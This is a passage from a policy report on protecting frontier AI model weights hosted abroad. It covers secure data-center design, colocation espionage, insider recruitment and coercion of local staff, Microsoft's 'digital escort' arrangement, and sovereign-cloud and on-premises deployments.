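RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes to build security into the whole facility from the start. It aims for Security Level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, which means protection against the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes between the parts let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components meet their specifications.

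RAND also favors minimal hardware with only the features that inference needs, which leaves engineers fewer features to defend. RAND says proven technologies are enough to build such a center today, but it also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim still needs to be tested in practice.

RAND admits that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. These limits would rule out much of what developers now sell. An AI agent that searches the web or works in a customer's files needs more connectivity than a chatbot does, and developers like to update their serving software often. Restricted access would also slow repairs, such as replacing a broken server. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, whose users may accept these limits.

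Physical access is also harder to restrict abroad. A developer can usually expect the police in its own country to help keep intruders out, but in a foreign region the police themselves might try to break in. Strict partitioning and minimal hardware would still slow them down and could allow time for an erasure, but the developer would be defending the building against a state that controls the surrounding streets, the power supply and the network cables.

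Ordinary data centers don't yet have a dedicated standard to meet. IAPS complained that none existed for AI data centers. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. It may become the starting point for a standard.

### Shared buildings

Many companies avoid the cost of a whole building by renting racks in a shared one, an arrangement called colocation. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, published in the national security publication Lawfare, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that this lets a Chinese company rent space inches from an American developer's servers. They say colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. This suggests that most shared sites are small and that much of the world's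 computing happens in large single-user buildings.

Shah and Feldman warn mainly about companies that train their most advanced models in shared buildings. Inference regions may be a better example of the risk. Training a leading model takes so many chips in one place that it usually justifies a dedicated site. But a developer that needs only a few racks to satisfy a local-processing rule has good reason to rent them in a shared hall. Space is also scarce in Southeast Asia, where Shah and Feldman say American and Chinese firms compete for the same buildings. Landlords rarely publicize who their other tenants are.

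They argue that a tenant or technician with regular access could get past keycards, cameras and logs, then plant surveillance equipment or replace parts with altered ones. The hardware studies make this kind of tampering plausible, because they show that cheap devices can defeat expensive protections. But a neighboring tenant would still have to open the developer's locked rack and, for the known attacks, the servers inside. Equipment in the next rack might pick up electromagnetic emissions, the side channel that worries IAPS, but it is uncertain whether it could extract anything useful amid interference from other machines in a crowded hall.

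The article documents no case of someone stealing weights, or anything else, from a neighboring rack. It opens with a Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 because it was close to a nuclear missile base. That shows officials take proximity seriously, but they were worried about the base. Shah and Feldman also cite flaws in the software that divides machines among customers, but these threaten customers on the same machine whether or not the building is shared.

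Shah used to be a national security official at the Commerce Department, and the article presents the loss of two of that department's Biden-era policies as regrettable. One was a proposal to make American cloud companies verify their customers. The other, the January 2025 rule on weights, would have required data centers to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Separate servers would block attacks that run as software on a shared machine, but would do little to stop someone from another company in the same data center from physically tampering with the servers.

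For regions abroad, where American regulators have less power, Shah and Feldman ask developers at a minimum to find out who their neighbors are. This is sensible and inexpensive. A developer could negotiate a lease that requires the landlord to identify the other tenants and give notice when a new one arrives, or pay for a separate room with its own lock. Shah and Feldman also propose standards for entry, hardware checks and staff screening. Staff screening may matter more than the choice of neighbors because, as they point out, short-term local contractors often do the routine work on the servers.

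## How do locally hired staff change the risk?

An inference region needs people on site because some work, such as replacing a failed memory module, can't be done remotely. Most of these people will live in the host country. They may be as honest as the staff at headquarters, but the host state can question them, order them to help and imprison them. The risk to the weights depends on what each person's job allows them to do and how the state gets them to do it.

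### What each job allows

| Job | Touching the machines | Logging in | Signing or complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Can open the hall to others | No | Will usually obey police at the door |
| Hardware technician | Yes, including the inside of a server | Usually only to repair tools | Can follow an order to fit or remove a part |
| Network engineer | Cables and switches | Network equipment, not the servers | Can follow an order to copy or reroute traffic |
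| System administrator | Often never enters the hall | Yes, with the widest rights | Can follow an order to copy files or give access |
| Local manager | Rarely | Usually only to office systems | Can accept a legal order, approve visitors and sign for the company |

Administrators are the most obvious target, because one with wide enough rights can copy the weights from their desk, whereas a technician needs special equipment or a well-timed restart. A network engineer can't read the weights on a server but could remove a limit on outgoing traffic for a remote accomplice.

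The local manager usually can't copy the weights, but can approve a visit by "contractors" chosen by the state. The manager is also the person police are most likely to arrest, because the manager's name is on the company's local paperwork. In a small region, one person may hold several of the jobs in the table unless the developer pays to keep them separate.

### Recruitment

An intelligence service that recruits an employee usually offers something in return, such as money. Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees this way in 2014 and 2015, and both worked in the United States.

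One was Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) reproduces an appeals court's description of what he did. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for Saudi visitors, including Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. That December, in London, Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. Binasaker then emailed him a file about an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Abouammo repeatedly looked up the account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and sent two more payments of the same size after Abouammo had left the company.

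The other man, Ali Alzabarah, was a site reliability engineer who kept Twitter's hardware and software running, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Al-Ahmed v. Twitter, Inc* (2022). He began opening the same account after meeting Binasaker in May 2015. The day after Twitter's managers confronted him, he left the United States and resigned by email on the way, according to the criminal complaint described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. He later took a job at the crown prince's foundation. A plaintiff in the same district court's *Al-Sadhan v. Twitter, Inc* (2024) alleges that the two men opened more than 6,000 users' profiles.

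Only Abouammo stood trial. A jury convicted him on six counts in August 2022 and acquitted him on five. He also had to forfeit $242,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. He left prison in June 2025 while his appeal was pending. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried that charge in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his convictions for fraud and for acting as a foreign agent, according to Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

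Model weights are too large to send in a text message, as a phone number can be, so either man would have found a copy of them much harder to pass on. The method of using an employee's access applies more directly. Abouammo didn't run servers, but his account could still open confidential records, so a developer should list what each account can open and not rely on job titles. An inference region also needs people who do Alzabarah's job. Twitter's logs recorded the lookups, which helped prosecutors years later, but a developer has to stop a copy of the weights before it leaves.

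A check at hiring would probably have missed Abouammo, because he joined Twitter in 2013 and met Binasaker the following year. A rule limiting access to US citizens would not have excluded him either.

Recruiting an insider doesn't require a foreign site, but a foreign site makes it easier. Binasaker had to meet Abouammo while traveling, and the FBI eventually investigated the payments. A host state's intelligence service can meet a technician any evening after work, and the police who would investigate a bribe answer to the same government.

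### A secret duty to help

A state whose laws allow it can order an employee to help and forbid them to tell their employer, so it doesn't need to find one who would take a bribe. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to "meaningfully resist a direct request" from the security forces. He added that an intelligence service could place one of its own officers in a technical job.

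The wording of a country's law determines which staff are exposed to government demands. India's Section 69 puts the duty to assist on people in charge of a computer, which describes an administrator much better than a guard or a visiting contractor. China's intelligence law covers every citizen, so Chinese agencies could ask a guard to open a door or a network engineer to ignore an alarm.

An employee who takes the law seriously may be more likely to obey such an order than one who doesn't. Calling that disloyalty would be unfair, since refusing could mean years in prison. The employer would have no warning. Public cases don't reliably show how often states use this power on individual employees.

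### Arrest and threats

Threats can work even when the state has no legal right to what it wants. In September 2021, Russian agents came to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her to get an opposition voting app taken down within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, where she checked in under an assumed name, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *How Putin's Pre-War Moves Against Google and Apple Prepared His Clampdown*.

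Google and Apple removed an opposition voting app from their Russian stores on September 17, as three days of voting for parliament began. A person close to Google attributed the removal to threats to imprison local employees, according to Meyer (2021), in *Apple and Google’s removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*. Court bailiffs had visited Google's Moscow office that week, and the head of a parliamentary committee had said publicly that staff could face criminal charges.

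Brazil had gone further five years earlier. On March 1, 2016, police there jailed Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, because its subsidiary WhatsApp had not handed over messaging data for a drug-trafficking investigation. An appeals judge overturned the arrest order, and Dzodan left jail after nearly 24 hours (Haynes 2016, *Facebook executive released from jail in Brazil*). According to PEN America's *Brazil*, WhatsApp had repeatedly told the police that it didn't have the information, because it encrypts messages and doesn't store them. Dzodan worked in sales for the parent company and could hardly have produced the data himself, although CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, attributes the arrest to his own refusal to hand it over.

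WhatsApp said it had nothing to hand over, whereas Google could do what Russia demanded. An AI developer could also comply, because its headquarters always has the weights. It would have a stronger reason than Google to refuse, since a company can restore an app it has removed but can't take back a model it has handed over. Even so, executives who know that a colleague is in jail may look for a way to comply.

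These cases involve arrest, but threatening an employee's parent or child would work the same way and leave even less trace. Moving the employee to a hotel would not protect relatives who live elsewhere in the country.

A background check can find debts, undisclosed foreign contacts and past dishonesty, so it helps somewhat against recruitment. It does little against a secret order or a threat, because both can compel people who don't want to harm their employer. Local contractors' criminal records and references are also mostly in the host country, so a developer worried about the host government would have to rely partly on that government's files to screen them.

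### Microsoft's digital escorts

If a developer can't fully trust the people doing a job, it can have someone watch them. Microsoft did this for nearly a decade on the US Defense Department's cloud systems, as ProPublica revealed in July 2025. The department required anyone handling its most sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China, so it hired Americans with security clearances to supervise them as "digital escorts."

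An engineer in China would take on a repair request and join a video call with an escort in the United States. The engineer briefly explained the job, perhaps a firewall update, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. Because the engineer never had direct access, Microsoft could say that its foreign workers could not touch customer data.

But many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job from $18 an hour, requiring a clearance but listing technical skills only as "highly preferred." An escort who spoke anonymously said the contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who helped build the system,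 agreed that an engineer could give a malicious script a harmless name and the escort would have no idea.

A log or a witness may deter an engineer who fears punishment, but one acting on the orders of their own government has less to fear. Microsoft's side still had some reasonable points. Erickson said that the escorts provided a recording and a witness, and that the systems an engineer could disrupt were limited. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, called the remaining risk minimal because audit logs could alert the company to problems. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers did harm.

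The US standards agency NIST had already advised that escorts for on-site maintenance should be technically qualified. Microsoft chose not to hire Americans to do the work itself because of the cost. Indy Crowley, who presented the escort idea to the government, said that using US staff broadly would have made the cloud prohibitively expensive.

After the story was published, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July 2025, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into whether any of them had compromised national security. In September the Pentagon required escorts to be "technically qualified" in the system they open to others, ProPublica reports. Providers must also log the names and countries of origin of the escort and the person escorted, and the commands they ran. In December Congress turned the ban on staff from China into law and extended it to Russia, Iran and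 North Korea. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the status of its investigation, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*.

A developer with a region abroad would probably have one of its employees escort local contractors during physical repairs. If a contractor replacing a memory module also installed a small board between the processor and the memory, as researchers have done to defeat confidential computing, an escort who had never seen the inside of a server would probably think it was part of the repair. Commands leave a written record that an expert can read the next day, but to check a hardware repair afterward, the developer would need video of the open server and someone who knows how it should look.

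The case also shows that customers can be unaware of who works on their systems. The security plan that Microsoft gave the Defense Department in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, and senior officials said they had not known about the escorts. A developer renting machines abroad has less influence over its operator than the Pentagon has over Microsoft. The developer may vet the local technicians carefully and still not learn that the operator's remote support team works in a third country.

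### What staff controls cost

Four controls could limit what local staff can do, or what a state can gain by pressuring them. The table shows estimates of how well each would work against the different kinds of pressure. The estimates are judgments based on the cases above, since nobody has tested the controls at an inference region.

| Control | Recruitment | Secret order | Arrest or threats |
|---|---|---|---|
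| Two local people for every task | Strong | Very weak | Weak |
| No local administrator rights | Strong for logins, weak for hardware | Strong for logins, weak for hardware | The same, unless headquarters gives in |
| Rotating expatriate staff | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Local office without technical power | Strong in the office, none in the data hall | Strong in the office, none in the data hall | Weak; the state can still jail people |

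A two-person rule forbids anyone to open a server or change its settings alone. If one technician in 50 would take a bribe, and the two people on a shift were independent, both would take one in only 1 of 2,500 pairs. But colleagues are not independent. Abouammo, for example, told the FBI that he felt bad about having introduced Alzabarah, his colleague at Twitter, to Saudi officials. The rule adds almost no protection against a secret order, because the state can give the same order to both people.

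Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness, so a two-person rule takes about ten. The second person must also understand the work. An escort paid $18 an hour earns about $37,000 a year, and an engineer who could spot a suspicious command or circuit board would cost several times as much. Labor law is unlikely to forbid the rule, but a region with a few racks may not have enough business to pay for it.

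The second person can instead sit at headquarters and approve each login or change remotely. The host state then has nobody local who can complete the task alone. This works well for software, but a remote approver can't physically stop a technician who is already at an open server.

A developer can go further and give no local employee administrator rights. Engineers in the home country would do all work that requires a login, and local staff would replace parts. The developer would need engineers at home on call at all hours, and repairs would take longer when the network was down. In a rented region, the developer would also have to persuade the operator to restrict its own administrators. A local-operator rule may forbid this arrangement, as may the citizenship rules of some European sovereign clouds. American officials can't easily call such rules unreasonable, because the Pentagon restricts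 foreign access to its own systems.

Headquarters could also give local staff an inexpensive way to signal that they are under pressure, such as a special code that cuts off their access. But an employee who used it after receiving a secret order might break the law by revealing the order, so the signal would be safest to use against threats with no legal basis.

Expatriates are harder than local hires for the host state to recruit quietly or to reach through relatives, and they can go home after a posting of six months or a year, but they are just as easy to arrest. They also need housing and flights on top of their salaries, and frequent rotation means the people watching the machines are always fairly new to them. Filling 20 posts with six-month postings takes 40 moves a year.

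The host state also decides who gets a work visa. It can delay visas until the developer has to hire locally, or refuse them to the most experienced candidates. Many countries forbid employers to reject applicants because of their nationality, and some require companies to reserve a share of jobs for citizens. A developer would struggle to defend a rule against hiring Indians in Mumbai. It could more easily defend requiring all staff to work at headquarters for several years before they get sensitive access, a requirement Indian employees could also meet. But an Indian engineer who came home after those years would again be within reach of Indian police, probably with family nearby.

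The remaining option is to limit the local office to sales and administration. This protects the weights from a frightened employee, but Dzodan's arrest shows that it doesn't protect the employee. The developer could also do without a local office if the law allowed it. Russia prevented this by ordering 13 of the largest technology companies to keep employees in the country, according to *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork for crackdown* (Miller and Menn, 2022).

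Even where no such order exists, a data center needs guards and technicians. A developer can move them onto the operator's payroll, which makes it harder to use them to pressure headquarters, but they remain just as close to the machines. If relations with the host state broke down, the developer could fly its own managers out within a day. It would need to shut the model down and erase the weights before they left, because no one from the developer would be there to watch the remaining staff.

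## Who controls the weights in a sovereign cloud?

In a sovereign cloud, the developer may have no staff near the machines. Providers build these clouds so that a country or bloc controls the data and operations, and the provider's home state does not. Suppose a German ministry wants to use a leading American model on its files. It asks for machines in Germany, local staff, and a guarantee that the US government can't read its data or switch off the service. The developer, however, wants to keep the operator, the ministry and the German state away from the weights, and to be able to stop the service if something goes wrong.

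The ministry and the developer can agree about secrecy, because confidential computing protects both the ministry's prompts and the developer's weights. Control is harder to share, because the ministry doesn't have the independence it asked for if the developer can switch the model off from California, but the developer has lost control of a copy if the ministry can keep it running over the developer's objection.

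Cloud companies' promises mostly cover the customer's data rather than the developer's weights. AWS advertises "Zero Operator Access" for Mantle, its newer software for running models. According to Fröhlich and Söldner in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, this means operating staff can never view inputs and outputs. A developer would need a separate promise that the same staff can't copy the model. The developer may also be unable to monitor for misuse, because customers who want to keep the provider out rarely want their prompts sent to the developer for review.

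### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with a first Region in the German state of Brandenburg. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (Isik, 2026), a presentation by AWS's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, gives the seller's account of the terms. Only EU residents located in the EU run the data centers and provide support, and AWS is gradually moving to a staff of only EU citizens. A new German parent company, managed by EU citizens, owns three local subsidiaries. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* (Patience, 2026) reports that the cloud's identity, billing and control systems are separate from the rest of AWS. AWS estimates that customers pay 10 to 15 percent more than in its ordinary Frankfurt Region.

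AWS runs its European Sovereign Cloud itself, whereas a third party operates its cloud in China, as cloudonaut's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)* points out.

The staffing rules do little to protect the weights from the host state, because German police can question staff in Brandenburg just as easily whether they are EU citizens or only residents. Staff must currently be EU residents but can hold any passport, so an American or Chinese engineer who lives in Munich could qualify. The citizens-only rule will exclude that engineer, along with any American a developer sends to Germany to look after its model.

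AWS's promises about independence matter more for weights. Isik says the cloud can run indefinitely if it loses contact with the rest of the world, and that authorized staff in Europe have independent access to a replica of the source code needed to maintain it. AWS also promises "zero operational control outside of EU borders" in its launch release, which ITWeb carried as *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe*.

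Suppose an American developer placed a closed model (one whose weights it keeps private) in this cloud and kept the decryption key in California. Every restart would depend on a message from outside the EU. AWS could treat the model as an exception to its promise, but a customer who paid extra for independence would probably object. Satisfying that customer would require keeping the key in the EU, with someone there who could release it. The developer also could not use a timer that erases the weights when the connection fails, because the cloud is designed to keep running without that connection.

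A security incident would test whether operational control stays in Europe. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* (2026) advises buyers to ask who can do what, and from where, during an incident, and what steps an emergency override involves. A developer should ask the same questions. If AWS's specialists in Seattle can log in to stop a theft, someone outside Europe has operational control. Otherwise, the developer depends on a smaller team in Europe to notice and stop the theft.

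The company's legal structure also affects control of the weights, perhaps in ways its designers didn't intend. Patience writes that the CLOUD Act may lead European customers to doubt that an American-owned cloud can be fully sovereign. For an American developer, American ownership is mildly reassuring because the US government can still put pressure on Amazon. But the German managing directors have to follow European law. If they could lawfully refuse an American demand for a customer's files, they might also refuse an American order to shut down a model that German hospitals were using.

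### Models in Brandenburg

In May 2026 AWS announced that it would add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral AI and OpenAI to the European cloud in the coming months. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. On September 25, *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) reported that Google's Gemma 4 was available there and called it the first open-weight family in that cloud. If so, the Mistral and OpenAI models had not yet arrived.

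AWS offers Gemma 4 in three sizes in its sovereign cloud and processes all requests to the model in Brandenburg. It doesn't offer global routing from this cloud, so any model that customers use there has to run within it. By default, AWS doesn't share prompts or answers with the model's developer, although it may keep limited data for certain models to detect abuse.

The conflict of aims does not arise with Gemma 4, because Google has released the weights under a permissive license. It is largely absent with Nova 2 Lite too, because Amazon owns both the model and the cloud. The conflict is hardest to avoid with a closed model from another company. No such model appears in the May announcement or the September report, and there was no clear sign by early December that AWS had added one, though it may have done so with little publicity.

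No developer has said that it considers Brandenburg unsafe, and hardware is another possible explanation. The G6 machines that AWS (2026) added there in May have up to eight accelerators with 24 gigabytes of memory each, or 192 gigabytes in total. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, which take up 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on one machine. A one-terabyte model would need at least six machines. However, G6 machines are the ones customers rent, and AWS may run its own model service on larger ones.

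Closed developers put their weights in ordinary Regions abroad. AWS already served Claude Opus 5 from Stockholm and Ireland, and in October 2026 Anthropic began processing requests for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 inside India, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock*. Claude's weights are therefore now in India, where they are subject to the country's broad decryption law. These deployments also show that a general refusal to serve closed models from other countries is not what kept them out of Brandenburg.

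### OpenAI for Germany

In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a planned service for public employees and researchers (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would supply the model, and SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run the service using Microsoft's Azure technology.

The companies did not say which models they would offer, who would hold the key to the weights, or whether OpenAI could switch off a model without help from Delos. Microsoft would presumably have to supply updates to its software. If Delos installed updates it could not fully inspect, Microsoft would keep some influence over the machines even if none of its staff could log in.

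SAP intended to expand Delos to 4,000 accelerators, which is enough to run a leading model. At thirteen accelerators per one-terabyte model, Delos could hold about 300 copies. SAP planned to expand through both its own infrastructure and colocation providers. Using a colocation provider would add another company to the three already involved.

The companies planned to launch the service in 2026, but it is unclear whether they have done so. In June, SAP (2026) still listed Delos Cloud among its sovereign products. The German government gave Deutsche Telekom and SAP the contract for a shared AI platform for federal, state and local authorities. Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* (2026) says the platform will run on Telekom's infrastructure. OpenAI for Germany may therefore face a strong competitor for the same customers.

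The German state would be both host and customer. A ministry that wanted more access to the model could ask for it in a contract negotiation, before anyone considered a court order. OpenAI could refuse, but the operator might find it harder to do so because the state would be one of its most important customers.

### S3NS and Bleu

Two French ventures separate the operator more fully from the American company that supplies the technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales, uses Google's cloud technology. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Microsoft launched its partner clouds in France and Germany in 2025, according to ITPro's *What the new AWS European Sovereign Cloud means for enterprises*.

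Thales is now copying the S3NS model in Germany. TelecomTV's *DT, Thales add fuel to Germany’s sovereign services fire* reports that Thales will set up a German company that is legally and operationally independent of Google Cloud, and staffed and managed by German employees. The company was due to open by the end of 2026. The head of Thales in Germany said customers would get Google's technology "under full German control", protected from foreign law.

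That promise would be awkward if Google placed its closed Gemini models in such a cloud, because Google would be both the developer that wants to protect its weights and the foreign company that customers want to keep out. Its engineers would need access to the machines to investigate a suspected theft themselves, but that access would make the operator less independent than Thales says. Open-weight models would not raise this problem, and it is unclear whether S3NS or Bleu offers any closed frontier model.

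The German company will also provide backup and disaster recovery for S3NS's customers in France. This is sensible for documents, but if a customer needed a closed model to stay available after the loss of the French site, the weights would have to be ready in Germany too. The developer would then have to deal with two host states, even if only one customer needed the backup.

### In the customer's own building

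Some customers want the machines on their own premises, and Google and Microsoft both sell systems for this. Microsoft's Azure Local, for example, is Microsoft-managed hardware in the customer's facility, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is testing out private on-premises 'AI Factories'*. An installation can also be disconnected, meaning it works without any network link to the provider.

A disconnected installation gives the customer the most independence and the developer the least control. The key has to be kept in the building because the machines can't retrieve it from elsewhere. Updates are carried in on a drive, and the developer learns about a theft only if the customer reports it. The developer could make the model stop after 90 days unless a technician brings a new license, but like the erasure timer, this license would depend on hardware the customer holds.

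The likely customers include armies and intelligence agencies, for which a network connection is a security risk. When one of them is the customer, the host state doesn't need a court order to get physical access to the hardware, because it already owns the building and employs the guards. The developer is relying on the contract and on whatever protection the hardware gives against a skilled laboratory trying to extract the weights.

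AWS and Anthropic chose a less isolated version in December 2026, when they made Claude available on customers' premises for the first time. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines in what it calls an AI Factory. One installation can serve a single company or a group that the customer trusts, such as the agencies in a national AI program.

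The announcement offers the developer more than most. Amazon says it meets security requirements set by Anthropic but doesn't specify them. Its Nitro v7 security hardware is supposed to prevent operators from accessing the accelerators, which could protect the weights as well as the prompts. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) cites TechCrunch as reporting that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run there. This is second-hand, but it is rare evidence of a security feature influencing where a developer puts its weights. A promise about AWS's own operators offers less protection if a customer's guard lets someone open the server.

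AWS also keeps a connection to the site. Inference and automated safety checks run inside the customer's data center, and the prompts and answers stay there, but management and software updates pass through an outside AWS Region, according to GIGAZINE's *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に*. AWS can therefore probably stop the service remotely while the connection is up. Local safety checks are a reasonable compromise on monitoring, since the developer can still block dangerous requests without seeing them.

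The first interested customers are in Turkey and Brazil, which have very different courts. Infobae quotes an executive of Akbank, a Turkish bank, who says local rules require banks to keep their systems and data in Turkey. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Akbank as already using Claude on premises, but Amazon says only that the bank is looking to do so. Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, is only exploring the idea.

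Customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and Wheatley reports that Fable is available in a limited number of regions. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* reports that OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories, depending on geography, and stresses that the customer doesn't download the model. That accurately describes the sale, but the weights still have to be on machines in the customer's building. If twenty banks in one country each bought an installation, the developer would have to protect the weights in twenty buildings, each with its own guards and visitors, where it might otherwise have had one region.

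### The arrangements compared

The table combines the published terms with inferences from how each arrangement works. "Probably" marks the inferences.

| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | OpenAI for Germany | S3NS and Bleu | Disconnected installation | Claude in an AI Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Probably AWS or a landlord | SAP, perhaps also colocation landlords | Unclear | Customer | Customer |
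| Operator | AWS's German companies | Delos Cloud, owned by SAP | Thales for S3NS; Orange and Capgemini's venture for Bleu | Probably the customer or a local contractor | AWS |
| Administrator rights | AWS staff in the EU | Probably Delos staff | Local staff | Probably people on site | AWS staff, with limits set by Nitro |
| Custody of the weights' key | Probably in the EU, for a closed model | Not announced | Unclear | On site | Not announced |
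| Can the developer cut off or erase the model? | Probably only through staff in the EU | Not announced | Probably only with the operator's help | No, while disconnected | Cut it off, probably; erasure is unclear |
| Whose courts can give orders? | German courts; American courts, through Amazon | German courts; American courts, through OpenAI and Microsoft | French courts; American courts, for whatever Google or Microsoft still controls | The customer's country; American courts, for the provider | The customer's country; American courts, through AWS and Anthropic |
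| Models in late 2026 | Gemma 4; Nova 2 Lite and others announced | OpenAI's, but not announced which | Unclear | Unclear | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku; Fable in some regions |

The best-documented case of a closed model hosted abroad is in the last column, where an American company still operates the machines. In that case, Anthropic accepted a foreign building and landlord, but not a foreign operator. OpenAI for Germany would be a harder test, because SAP's staff would have the access that AWS's staff have in an AI Factory.

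### Is an allied operator safer?

A foreign operator could still be the better choice. Suppose a developer promises to open a German region within six months. It rents racks in a shared hall, hires contractors through an agency and copies its access rules from a data center in Virginia. An established German operator might already have trained staff, a guarded building and years of experience with government files. A thief from a third country could then find it much easier to steal the weights from the developer's own region.

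SAP's own cloud, which is separate from Delos, is an example of what such an operator can offer. In 2026, after an evaluation of about 12 months, Germany's information security agency authorized it to process documents classified as restricted. SAP says only security-cleared personnel run the data centers. A developer in a hurry would have trouble matching that. But the authorization is only a step toward full approval, and the evaluators were considering government documents, which are less valuable to most thieves than a leading model.

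Court supervision helps too. A German operator that receives a doubtful order can hire lawyers and ask a judge to cancel it. A large public company also has a reputation to defend, while an employee of a small contractor may do what the police say. But this protection depends on the operator being allowed to object, and preferably to tell the developer before anyone copies the weights. An allied country also may not require court supervision. India is a friendly democracy, but its decryption law does not require a judge.

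The argument's weakness is that Germany itself vets the operator's staff, so their clearances are no obstacle to its own intelligence service. An operator that depends on government contracts also has a reason to stay on good terms with the ministries that award them. A developer worried mainly about criminals and hostile third states is probably safer with a good German operator than with a region it has built in a hurry. If the developer is worried about the German state, it should prefer to keep its own people in charge, or keep the weights out of Germany.

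A developer could try to get both advantages by hiring the experienced operator for the building and repairs while keeping the logins and keys itself. That would suit the developer, but a customer who wanted to keep the Americans out would probably not call the result sovereign.

### Continuity instead of possession

The conflict would be easier to settle if customers cared less about where the machines are. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes this shift in discussing a new American program to promote AI exports. It argues that sovereignty "is not control over physical location, but continuity under crisis." A government should ask whether its services will keep working in a crisis, and a provider with data centers in many countries can often keep them running better than a single national site can.

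CNAS cites two disasters in which keeping everything in one place made the damage worse. In 2021, a fire at OVH's data center in Strasbourg destroyed data belonging to thousands of customers who had no off-site backup. In 2026, Iran's strikes disrupted banking and payments in the UAE, where data residency rules limited customers' ability to switch to machines abroad.

This reasoning applies even better to model weights than to customer data, because the developer has other copies of its model. A bank loses its records if the only copy is in a building that burns down, but it can still use the model if it has a connection to another copy and permission to use it. A developer could prepare for a disaster in Dubai by reserving capacity in Frankfurt and Mumbai, without ever putting the weights in Dubai.

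CNAS does consider local machines appropriate for the most sensitive work, together with confidential computing, and suggests that the export program help pay the extra cost. It also wants American companies to work with local partners. CNAS aims to help American companies win foreign customers, so it has a reason to prefer a definition of sovereignty that American cloud companies can easily meet.

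The proposal works less well against the crisis many governments now have in mind, a cut-off ordered by Washington. In April, CNAS mentioned fears of American "kill switches" but said the fears might be overblown. Two months later, an American export order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Spare capacity in Frankfurt would not have helped, because the order applied to the models wherever they ran. Microsoft has promised to sue the American government if it orders services in Europe to shut down, ITPro reports, but a lawsuit could take months and Microsoft could lose.

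So a government can reasonably want continuity and still insist on having the model. It needs access to machines in other countries to survive a fire or a drone strike, but to survive an American ban it needs a model that works on machines at home without American permission. AWS designed its European cloud with something close to this in mind.

A developer might offer to leave an encrypted copy of the weights in Germany and deposit the key with a trustee in a third country, who would release it if the service stopped for political reasons. The ministry would have some assurance, and nobody in Germany could read the weights until then. But if an American export ban had caused the stoppage, releasing the key would probably violate the ban. Few American companies could openly promise to help a customer evade the US government's restrictions.

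Open-weight models offer a more practical fallback. CNAS recommends them for countries willing to accept weaker performance in exchange for more control. The German ministry could normally use a closed model from abroad and keep Gemma 4 ready in Brandenburg in case it lost the connection or permission to use the closed model. The developer would keep its best weights out of Germany, and the ministry would have a model that nobody could take back. Staff would notice the drop in quality after a switch, and the ministry would need to test any software built around the closed model with Gemma 4 beforehand.

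## How were weights to be protected in the United Arab Emirates?

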